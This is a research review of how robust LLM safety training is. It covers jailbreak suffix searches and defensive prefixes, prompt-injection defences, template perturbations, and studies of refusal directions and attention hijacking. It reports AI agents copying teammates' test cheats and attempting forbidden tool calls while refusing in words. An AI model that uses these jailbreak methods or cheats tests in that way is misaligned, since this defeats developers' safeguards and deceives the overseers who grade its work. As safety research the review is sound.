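A failed search is weak evidence that no working string exists. *RAISED* (2026), a study of defences against malicious instructions hidden in documents, used an automated attacker that learns from its partial successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the attacker had no partial successes to learn from, and *RAISED* doesn't count these runs as evidence of robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes searches of the 2023 kind as still unreliable against language models, and notes that skilled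 people often succeed where automated attacks fail. Researchers nevertheless keep using these searches as a standard test. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) presents the method as a representative attack of its type, with the same agreeing opening as its target.

### Searching for a string that protects refusal

The same kind of search can instead look for strings that make a model refuse. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) looked for a string of 20 tokens that an operator could add to every conversation to keep the model refusing harmful requests. Such a string is a defensive prefix, although this one comes after the user's message.

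A string that stops one attack may do nothing against the next, so Zhou and colleagues built the attacker into the search. Let $d$ be the defensive string and $A(x)$ the altered versions of a harmful request $x$ that a set of attacks can produce. In slightly simplified notation, the aim is

$$\min_{d}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x}, d), \qquad \text{where } \tilde{x} = \underset{x' \in A(x)}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x', d)$$

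$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when a harmful reply is likely, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is low when a refusal is likely. The right part selects the version of the request that is most dangerous with the current string in place. The left part then changes the string to make a refusal of that version more likely. A different version may be the most dangerous once the string has improved, so the program repeats the selection at intervals.

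The set of attacks contained adversarial suffixes, jailbreak prompts written by people, and PAIR, a method that uses a second language model to reword the request. The researchers ran the search on Llama-2-7B with only 25 requests, then tried the resulting string on other models. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time against GPT-4 with the string in place, and none succeeded against Llama-2.

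The drop to zero for Llama-2 is small, because the strongest attack had succeeded only 4% of the time without the string. The drop for GPT-4 is large, from 50% to 6%, even though the string came from a search on another company's model. But GPT-4's drop almost disappeared on a second set of requests, HarmBench. The table shows PAIR's success rate on both sets of requests.

| Model | JailbreakBench, without string | With string | HarmBench, without string | With string |
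|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% | 16% | 50.3% | 32.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 6% | 36.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 6% | 33.8% | 31.2% |

PAIR was one of the attacks used in the search, so an unfamiliar type of attack can't explain the difference. The two sets score replies differently, which may explain some of it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the requests are the reason, since HarmBench includes kinds the search never covered, such as requests to infringe copyright. If the string had strengthened a general principle against helping with harm, it should have helped more with new kinds of harm.

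The string slightly reduced the models' performance in ordinary use. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, Vicuna's score fell from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-4's from 9.32 to 9.20, while scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. Some replies to short messages mentioned the string. The researchers were surprised that the models didn't start refusing harmless requests, because the search had used only harmful ones.

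### A learned prefix and learned vectors

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, didn't leave ordinary use to chance. Their program alternates between improving an attack string and improving a 15-token defensive prefix, which goes before the user's message. It scores the prefix on harmful and harmless requests together:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

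The first term is low when the model is likely to answer a harmless question well, and the second is low when it is likely to refuse a harmful request under attack. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on staying helpful but weakens protection against attacks.

The prefix cut the average success rate of five kinds of attack from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. A version found on two Vicuna models also protected GPT-4, cutting the PAIR attack's success rate from 34% to 2%. MT-Bench scores rose slightly for the two open models but fell from 9.32 to 8.77 for GPT-4.

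The studies' baselines differ too much for these figures to show that this prefix is better than the earlier string. For adversarial suffixes against an undefended Llama-2-7B, Zou and colleagues report a success rate of 84% on new requests, Mo and colleagues 36% and Zhou and colleagues 2%.

A third method adds vectors to the input instead of text. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the model's parameters unchanged and learned five new vectors to put in front of the input. These vectors contain about 20,000 numbers in total, while the model has eight billion parameters.

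The vectors protect a disposition other than refusal. A model that reads a web page or an email for someone may find instructions that the user never gave, and developers want the model to treat these as text and not carry them out. Chen and colleagues trained the vectors on about 51,000 examples of ordinary tasks, half of which contained an injected instruction that the model was supposed to ignore.

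In one test, AlpacaFarm, the injected text told the model to print a certain word. Llama3-8B obeyed 51.4% of the time without the vectors and 0.5% with them. With the vectors, it also scored slightly higher on a test of ordinary usefulness, and three other models' scores rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. When an attacker who knew the vectors searched for a string to add to the injected text, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time without the vectors and 37.5% with them. Training all of Llama3-8B's parameters on the same kind of examples lowered the success rate to 2.9%. The other three models also resisted these attacks better when all their parameters were trained than when the vectors were added to their input.

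### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the success rates above come from attackers who hadn't adapted to the defensive prefix. Mo and colleagues also let attackers run their search with the prefix in place. The success rate of adversarial suffixes rose from 1% to 23% on Vicuna and from 0% to 12% on Llama-2. Both higher rates are still well below those for the undefended models.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test and saw almost no change. PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% on Vicuna, and no attack succeeded on Llama-2. But when Nasr and colleagues later tested the method with stronger attacks, those attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time, and the same kinds of attack worked with and without the string. The string seems to have made the model more likely to refuse under familiar attacks, without making it refuse in new kinds of situations.

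A defensive prefix has to hold against every attack anyone thinks of, while an adversarial suffix needs to work only once, so the failure of a defensive prefix doesn't show that refusal is harder to strengthen than to weaken. In fact, Zhou and colleagues found that searching for a defensive string took about an eighth as much computation as searching for an adversarial suffix.

Defensive strings may also leave token depth unchanged. The two text-based searches favor strings that make a refusal likely from the first word of the reply, just as the 2023 search favors strings that make agreement likely. A model with a defensive prefix might therefore begin with "I am sorry" more reliably but still finish a harmful answer that someone else has started. Researchers could test this by keeping the defensive string in the prompt and prefilling the reply with the start of a harmful answer.

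### Restored or imposed?

Fifteen or twenty tokens can strengthen refusal without changing any parameters, which suggests that the model could already refuse these requests and that something failed to trigger the refusal. Zhou and colleagues read their results this way, noting that the search took little compute and that the models still answered harmless requests. The search did not penalise strings for causing needless refusals, so the distinction between harmful and harmless requests must have come from the model. The probe studies described earlier also fit this reading, since they found that models represent the harm in a request even while complying with it.

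Mo and colleagues also compared their prefix with a hand-written reminder in the prompt. On Llama-2, the reminder lowered the attacks' average success rate from 32.6% to 1.4%, nearly as far as the prefix did. A few ordinary sentences can hardly have taught the model to refuse, so the disposition must have been there already. On Vicuna, which has had less safety training, the reported rates with and without the reminder are identical for all five attacks, which is odd enough to suggest a mistake.

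On the rival reading, the string imposes behaviour that the model didn't have, and the unchanged parameters don't rule this out. In another test, Zou and colleagues searched for messages that would make a model write a particular harmful text word for word. The texts averaged 16 tokens, and the search succeeded for 88% of them on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2. The parameters didn't change there either, but nobody would say that Llama-2 was disposed to write those exact words. A long enough search can apparently get a model to do things that its training never prepared it for. An adversarial suffix might likewise succeed more because the search is powerful than because the refusal training is weak.

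The learned vectors are the strongest case for imposed behaviour. On average, they are more than a hundred times as large as the vectors for ordinary tokens, measured by the sum of their absolute values, so no text could put the model in the same state. A plain reminder to ignore instructions in the data did much less. It reduced obedience to them from 51.4% to 34.6% in Llama3-8B and had no benefit in Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues needed tens of thousands of examples to find the vectors, so the process looks more like a small amount of extra training than a reminder.

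Vicuna should help decide between the readings for refusal, because a string can't restore refusal that training never instilled. The evidence is mixed. Against hand-written jailbreak prompts, the string from Zhou and colleagues lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna only from 79% to 70%, which they attribute to its lack of safety training. But the same string lowered the rate for adversarial suffixes from 58% to 0%, and the prefix from Mo and colleagues worked about as well on Vicuna as on Llama-2. Vicuna is also an imperfect test because it probably learned some refusal behavior from ChatGPT's replies.

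A base model would be a better comparison. Researchers could run the same defensive search, with the same budget, on a base model and on the aligned model made from it, then test both strings on new harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous. Qi and colleagues have shown that a base model will continue a refusal that someone else has started, so producing refusals would prove little. The string would have to make the model refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones. If this works only in the aligned model, safety training must have supplied the disposition. If it works equally well in both, the model either learned the distinction in pretraining or got it from the search.

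A search with an arbitrary target could distinguish between those last two possibilities. For example, researchers could look for a string that makes a model refuse questions about gardening and answer everything else, which safety training doesn't teach it to do. If such a string were as easy to find as a defensive one, and worked as well on new questions, the success of defensive strings would be little evidence of what training had put into the model. If it took far more searching or failed on new questions, that would be good evidence that defensive strings draw on a disposition the model already has.

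## Tests of ordinary changes: system prompts, formatting and framing

Strings found by a long search are weak evidence about everyday use, where most inputs vary for ordinary reasons. A developer leaves a stray space in a template, an operator rewrites the system prompt, or a user tells the same story in a different way. If changes like these alter a model's behaviour, a powerful search can't be the reason.

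These changes differ in how they should affect what a model does. A stray space should make no difference to whether a model refuses. A new detail about who did what carries moral information, and a sensible judge might change a verdict because of it. An instruction to check permissions before opening a file is legitimate, and developers train models to follow such instructions. A changed response is clean evidence of fragility only if the change to the input should have made no difference. When the input adds information or instructions, counting changed answers doesn't show whether the model gave them the right weight.

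### A stray space and missing markers

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) began with a mistake in another experiment. The researchers had added a space to the end of Vicuna's chat template, just before the reply begins, and the model started complying with harmful requests. They then tested eight small open models on 100 AdvBench requests, with and without the space.

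| Model | Complied without the space | Complied with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The effect was very large for Vicuna but small for Falcon and MPT, which complied nearly as often without the space. The study counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, and this method matched a manual check on 74 of 80 replies.

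This happens because of how models split text into tokens. A space normally belongs to the same token as the word after it, so a space is rarely a token of its own. In a sample of web text, Lin, Brown and colleagues found that a lone space most often came before a number. With the space added, many of the models began their replies with a number, which none did without it. The researchers think these models were starting a list, and a model that has begun a list of steps tends to finish it, much as it would after a prefill.

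Llama-2 normally writes a space as the first token of its reply, so an added space is familiar to it. To test whether this protects it, the researchers trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, but put a space in front of the examples for one copy. When a space was then added to harmful requests, the ordinary copy complied with 99% of them and the other with 23%. Since the examples were the same, the second copy had learned nothing more about harm and was only used to the format. Llama-2's resistance to the space is therefore poor evidence that its values are deeper than Vicuna's. The space barely lowered Mistral's score on mathematics problems, so in that model refusal was more fragile than mathematical ability.

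Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, made a larger change by removing all the template's markers. Another model judged the replies to 520 requests. The share of replies judged harmful rose from 0% to 50.0% for Llama-3, from 3.7% to 40.4% for Vicuna and from 6.3% to 76.9% for GPT-3.5. When they instead replaced the markers with those of a different template, the share was only 0.2% for Llama-3 and fell from its usual 22.9% to 9.0% for Mistral, but it still rose to 37.9% for Vicuna.

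Removing every marker does change the input's meaning somewhat, because the text no longer shows that an assistant is about to answer. A model may then continue the text as a base model would. The result still suggests that these models learned to refuse as part of playing the assistant, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that reinserting the markers restores refusals.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and companies that host their own models usually apply the template themselves. Jiang and colleagues, for example, couldn't remove the markers from Claude or Gemini because neither company's interface allowed it.

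### Rewording the request

But anyone can change the wording of a request, and newer studies still find that wording matters. *A methodological analysis* of older open models found that slight changes to a prompt altered attack success rates significantly, though less in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Mood Matters* (2026) changed only the grammatical form of harmful requests and tested 16 models from eight families. In every model, the conditional raised the attack success rate the most, by between 15 and 71 percentage points compared with a plain command, on a measure that allows ten attempts per request.

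Phrasing a request as a conditional can also change its meaning slightly, by turning a request for help into a hypothetical question. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) checked for such changes in tests of frontier models and found that some rewordings, especially indirect ones, had lost part of the harmful intent. Once the study accounted for this, the effect of rewording was smaller but still real. The same kinds of rewording also made models refuse a comparable share of harmless requests that they had previously answered. This looks more like an unclear boundary between what to refuse and what to answer than a weak disposition to refuse.

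Some answers change even when the input doesn't. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling settings. The model's decision varied at least once for 32% of the prompts, although for more than half of those prompts it was nearly always the same. A study that tests each prompt only once before and once after changing the input will count some of this variation as fragility.

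### The same job under three system prompts

A language model working as an agent can call tools, which are functions that look up records, change settings or send documents. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in invented workplaces, such as a school office where the assistant could open student records. In seven scenarios per workplace, the user wanted something the assistant wasn't supposed to provide. Some users tried a trick, such as a false claim of authority, and others simply asked. The tools returned made-up data, and a run counted as safe if a fixed set of rules detected no attempt to make a forbidden call.

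The neutral system prompt described the job and told the model to use its tools to help. The safety prompt added instructions to check authorisation before calling a tool, avoid sensitive data without permission and explain any refusal. The tool-use prompt instead added instructions to call tools first and use all of them. An operator might write sentences like these, unlike the defensive strings that researchers find by search. The table shows the share of safe runs, and each figure is based on about 750 runs.

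| Model | Neutral | Safety prompt | Tool-use prompt | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 |

Cartagena and Teixeira infer from Claude's narrow range that its safety is largely "training-intrinsic", and from GPT-5.2's wide range that much of its safety depends on the prompt. But a model that is already safe in 80% of runs can improve by at most 20 percentage points. Between the tool-use prompt and the safety prompt, unsafe runs fell by a larger factor for Claude (from 26% to 5%, a factor of five) than for GPT-5.2 (from 84% to 27%, a factor of three).

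Most of the movement was also in the right direction. Measured from the neutral prompt, the safety prompt accounts for 42 of GPT-5.2's 57 points and 15 of Claude's 21. Models are trained to follow an operator's instruction to be careful, so a wide range may partly show that this training worked. The fall under the tool-use prompt is more worrying, because an instruction to use tools freely doesn't authorise opening confidential records. For Claude that fall was only six points, which was not significant under the study's stricter test.

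The study also contains evidence against its own inference. A model that calls no tools at all is automatically safe, so the share of safe runs breaks down as

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(\text{no call}) + P(\text{call}) \times P(\text{safe} \mid \text{call})$$

For Claude under the neutral prompt, this is 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.24, or about 0.80. In nearly all of its safe runs, Claude made no tool call.

| Model and system prompt | No tool call | Safe, among runs with a call |
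|---|---|---|
| Claude, neutral | 74% | 24% |
| Claude, safety prompt | 93% | 33% |
| Claude, tool-use prompt | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2, neutral | 22% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2, safety prompt | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2, tool-use prompt | 2% | 14% |

In runs where the model called a tool, GPT-5.2's range is 4 points and Claude's is 9, which reverses their ranking. The system prompt mainly changed whether the models used tools and had little effect on how safely they used them. DeepSeek looked much safer with the tool-use prompt because the prompt somehow led it to make no calls in 35% of runs, up from 7%.

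Cartagena and Teixeira therefore attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools rather than to better judgement. That may be too harsh, because when someone asks for records they have no right to see, the correct response is to decline without opening them. The runs with a call are largely those in which the model had already failed to decline, and in most of the workplaces any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so low figures for those runs are almost guaranteed. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 runs of legitimate tasks, but a model that never used its tools would also have made none. Knowing how often Claude used its tools on those tasks would help to show whether it was refusing improper requests or just avoiding tools.

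The study's main finding is that some models refuse in words but still attempt the forbidden action. Under the tool-use prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude, the share was 7.2%. The final message comes after the calls, so some models may have looked up the data and then decided not to share it. Even so, someone who holds a principle about privacy would apply it to opening the file as well as to talking about it. The researchers suggest that training mostly rewards text and that its effects carry over only partly to tool calls, but their experiment can't confirm this.

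### Steady behaviour that is wrong

Results that vary little across system prompts can also be a bad sign. *MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) combined ten algebra problems with 15 descriptions of the user's situation, from a noisy airport to a stroke or a failed parachute. All 150 messages still ended by asking for help with the problem. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it lacked a boxed final answer, the format mathematics-trained models normally use.

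In the most serious situations, Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly 80% of the time, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 nano almost never refused and got more than 90% of the problems right. When a user mentioned a smell of burnt toast and a numb face, Qwen started solving the polynomial without first addressing the symptoms. The researchers also tried five system prompt conditions, from no prompt to an instruction to put the user's safety above everything else. That instruction made Llama refuse more often but had little effect on the strongest reasoning models.

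Qwen's narrow range suggests that its behaviour comes from training, and it probably does. But training instilled a robust habit of solving the problem, and robustness to the system prompt doesn't show whether a disposition is one that anybody would want.

The test is small, and its scoring is crude. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini often told the user to call for help and then solved the problem too. This counts as not refusing, but it is much better than ignoring the emergency. A model might also reasonably take a question asked in free fall as a joke. Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers in training produced the habit, but they say they can't prove it. Also, GPT-4.1 nano behaved much like Qwen, though it isn't a reasoning model.

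### Moral verdicts and the way a story is told

Trained dispositions include moral judgment as well as refusal. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested everyday moral advice with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, with the option of giving no verdict. The researchers compared the resulting 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts with each model's most common verdict on the original.

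| Kind of rewrite | Example | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | An added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | The same story in the third person | 24.3% |

The models did well on the surface edits, which are the clearest test here. When asked again about an unchanged post, they gave a different answer between 4% and 13% of the time, so most of the 7.5% of answers that changed after surface edits could be chance. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, since its answers changed 7.3% of the time after surface edits and 3.9% of the time when the question was repeated.

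Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but changed when the point of view did. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. But who is speaking can be morally relevant. A reader of a first-person account knows whose version it is and may discount it, whereas a third-person account seems to come from a neutral observer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly change how responsible or distant someone appears.

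Much of the apparent sensitivity to perspective may be sensitivity to how the question was asked. One of the two point-of-view rewrites kept the first person and mainly dropped the forum's jargon, ending with "Am I at fault?" It changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite. The instructions to the models also varied to suit each format.

In further tests that left the post unchanged, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%. The share changed by moving the instructions ranged from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. Moving them adds no moral information, so this result is better evidence of fragility than the results from the rewritten stories. However, these tests used only 100 original posts, chosen so that each of the four verdicts was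 equally common, which gave extra weight to the difficult cases.

Most of the instability is in difficult cases. Across all the rewrites, verdicts that the other party was at fault changed 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Replacing his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong led three of the four models to switch from blaming nobody to blaming him. A person's refusal to consider being wrong is some evidence about that person, though the models may have overreacted to it. People's verdicts on close cases also shift with framing.

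### Pushing the same choice in both directions

When rewriting a story changes a model's verdict, it can be unclear whether the model was yielding to pressure. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) made this easier to see in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* by running each choice three times, once with no cue, once with a cue towards option A and once with the same cue towards option B. The choices included which of two groups of people to save from death, questions about social stereotypes and everyday dilemmas. The cues were mostly single sentences, such as a statement of the user's preference or a survey result.

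On average, a cue moved the share of choices by 15.0, 17.7 and 12.3 percentage points on the three sets. Repeating the original question without a cue moved it by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one age group 47% of the time. One sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would do raised this to 95% or lowered it to 2%, depending on which group the sentence named.

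To compare the two directions, the study uses log-odds. Let $f_0$ be the share of choices for an option without a cue and $f_1$ the share with a cue in its favour. The strength of the cue is

$$s = \log \frac{f_1}{1-f_1} - \log \frac{f_0}{1-f_0}$$

A negative value means that the cue shifted the model's choices in the opposite direction from the one intended. In the DeepSeek case, the strengths are about 3.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other. On the first two sets, about 40% of the conditions where the models had no detectable preference at first showed a significant difference between directions. A model can therefore show no preference without a cue and still be easier to shift one way than the other.

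This isn't always a fault. On questions that invite negative stereotypes about poor people, the models tended to favour the stereotype, but cues moved them away from it more easily than further towards it. Backfires, which made up 17.7% of the significant effects on the life-saving choices, can also have a respectable cause, as the models' written reasoning often included objections to discrimination. But in a follow-up, the models' responses in 78% of the backfires identified the cue and denied that it had any effect, so their explanations are not a reliable guide to what happened.

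On the life-saving choices, reasoning before answering weakened the effect of emotional appeals, role-play and the user's stated preference by about two-thirds on average. But it more than tripled the effect of three worked examples, because the models took these as evidence of a hidden rule for the task. Looking for such a rule is sensible in most tasks but harmful when the examples are biased. Blandfort and colleagues say that their method doesn't directly measure values, and they leave open which kinds of influence a model should resist. The user's stated preference is information, and a model forced to choose between equal groups may have little else to go on.

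### A teammate's accepted cheat

A model's input can also include other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. Some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

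The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the teammate's influence, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A fairer comparison keeps the sentence and varies only the number of accepted cheats in the record. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time, up from 44%. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra, which had cheated 17% of the time, now did so 58% of the time.

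An accepted cheat might act as permission, or it might just show the agent a method that works. Vaid found support for both. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%, so approval matters, but copying remained common without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

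Whichever explanation is right, the record was evidence about what the graders would accept, and an agent could conclude from it that nobody enforced the rule. But the rule never changed, and no one with authority had lifted it. These agents gave an explicit prohibition too little weight against a sign that breaking it was advantageous. That is a poor result for depth in the sense of following a principle, although it isn't a clear test of robustness to input changes.

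The effect seems to depend largely on what the agent can still see. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. This is better evidence than a narrow range across system prompts, because the model behaved consistently and also followed its instructions. But it comes from a single type of task. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

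## Measurements inside the model

When a gibberish suffix or a stray space turns a refusal into compliance, the model may have stopped detecting that the request is harmful, or it may have detected the harm and complied anyway. The reply alone doesn't show which happened. In open models, researchers can investigate by recording the internal activity as the model reads a request, changing that activity, and seeing how the reply changes.

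### Finding the refusal direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list of numbers that represents a token. One can treat a list of several thousand numbers as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in this space that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers.

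They ran 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activity at the template tokens after the request, just before the reply begins. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x(t)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $S$ is the set of harmless ones, and $x(t)$ is the activity for request $t$. Most differences in topic, length and wording average out, leaving mainly what sets the harmful requests apart as a group.

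This gives one candidate direction per layer and token. The researchers chose among them using another 32 requests of each kind. The chosen direction had to stop refusals when removed, cause them when added, and otherwise leave the model behaving normally.

Normally the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. When the researchers subtracted the part of the activity along the chosen direction, refusals dropped sharply and the models produced unsafe replies. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by one to four points in the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA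 questions concern stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

In some models, removing this one direction out of thousands didn't remove all resistance to harmful requests. Their refusal may therefore be less shallow, in the sense of spread inside the network, than a single direction suggests. Llama-2-7B normally comes with a system prompt containing safety guidelines. With the direction removed, the model gave harmful replies to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without that prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something other than the direction was evidently keeping most replies harmless when the prompt was included. The system prompt had no such effect on Qwen 7B.

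Later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that could each switch refusal on or off, as described in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found is therefore effective for controlling refusal, but refusal may not depend on it alone.

### How a suffix suppresses it

Arditi and colleagues then used the refusal direction to examine an adversarial suffix. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B Chat normally refused and gave the model three versions of each: unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, they measured how closely the model's internal activity aligned with the refusal direction.

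The match was very strong for the unchanged requests and stayed strong with the random string. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless requests, so adding text doesn't by itself explain the drop. The test used only one suffix and one very small model, but Ball and colleagues' larger study of transfer, described earlier, also linked a suffix's success to how much it suppresses this direction.

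Arditi and colleagues looked at attention to see how the suffix did this. Each layer has several attention heads, which can draw on different parts of the earlier text. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but when the suffix was present, they drew mostly on the suffix.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used the 2023 search to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each aimed at a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

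The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked, one at a time, the routes by which the suffix could influence later tokens. Blocking the route from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply made nearly all the attacks fail. Blocking any other route only occasionally made an attack fail.

They also tried the reverse on 300 failed attacks, copying in what attention had delivered to the template tokens in a successful attack on the same request. This alone restored compliance in most cases, and also copying the activity for the first few reply tokens helped only a little more. The information that attention delivers to a handful of template tokens is therefore necessary for these attacks and mostly sufficient.

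To measure how much the suffix crowds out the request, Ben-Tov and colleagues split up what attention adds at the last template token. If $c$ is the total contribution in a layer and $c_{\text{suffix}}$ the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{c_{\text{suffix}} \cdot c}{c \cdot c}$$

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. In one example, the share of a request for bomb-making instructions began to fall after the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated from about the fifteenth. The successful suffixes contributed over one and a half times as much as other added text, including hand-written instructions to cooperate. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the twentieth layer. The pattern held even among attacks that the model refused, so a large share isn't just a side effect of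 compliance.

If the attacks work by crowding out the request, limiting the crowding should stop them. The researchers shrank the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. On a set of attacks chosen to succeed about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma, 16% for a small Qwen model and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of ordinary usefulness fell by at most about two points.

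This explains the fragility rather well, at least for this type of attack. Gemma's refusal seems to depend on a few template tokens picking up the harm in the request, and about twenty tokens of gibberish can displace nearly all the other information those template tokens take in. This explanation also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that reinserting template tokens in the middle of a harmful answer restores refusals.

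However, the suffixes do more than supply a compliant opening. When the researchers forced the reply to begin with agreement, the attack was more successful with one of these suffixes than with a meaningless string. Blocking the route to the template tokens still stopped most of these prefilled attacks. This supports the possibility raised earlier that a suffix also weakens resistance later in the reply. If it does, its success is weak evidence of small token depth.

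### Blind to the harm, or disconnected from it?

The refusal direction is named for its effect, and what it represents is unclear. Arditi and colleagues say that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". In that case, a suffix that suppresses it would keep the model from detecting the harm. But if the model represents harm separately, the suffix may only keep that information from triggering a refusal.

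Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. Because models usually refuse harmful requests, the researchers used cases in which a model makes a mistake, such as answering a harmful request. At the last token of the request, the model's internal activity reflected whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to answer it. At the last template token, the activity reflected whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so a harmful request that it answered looked like a harmless one.

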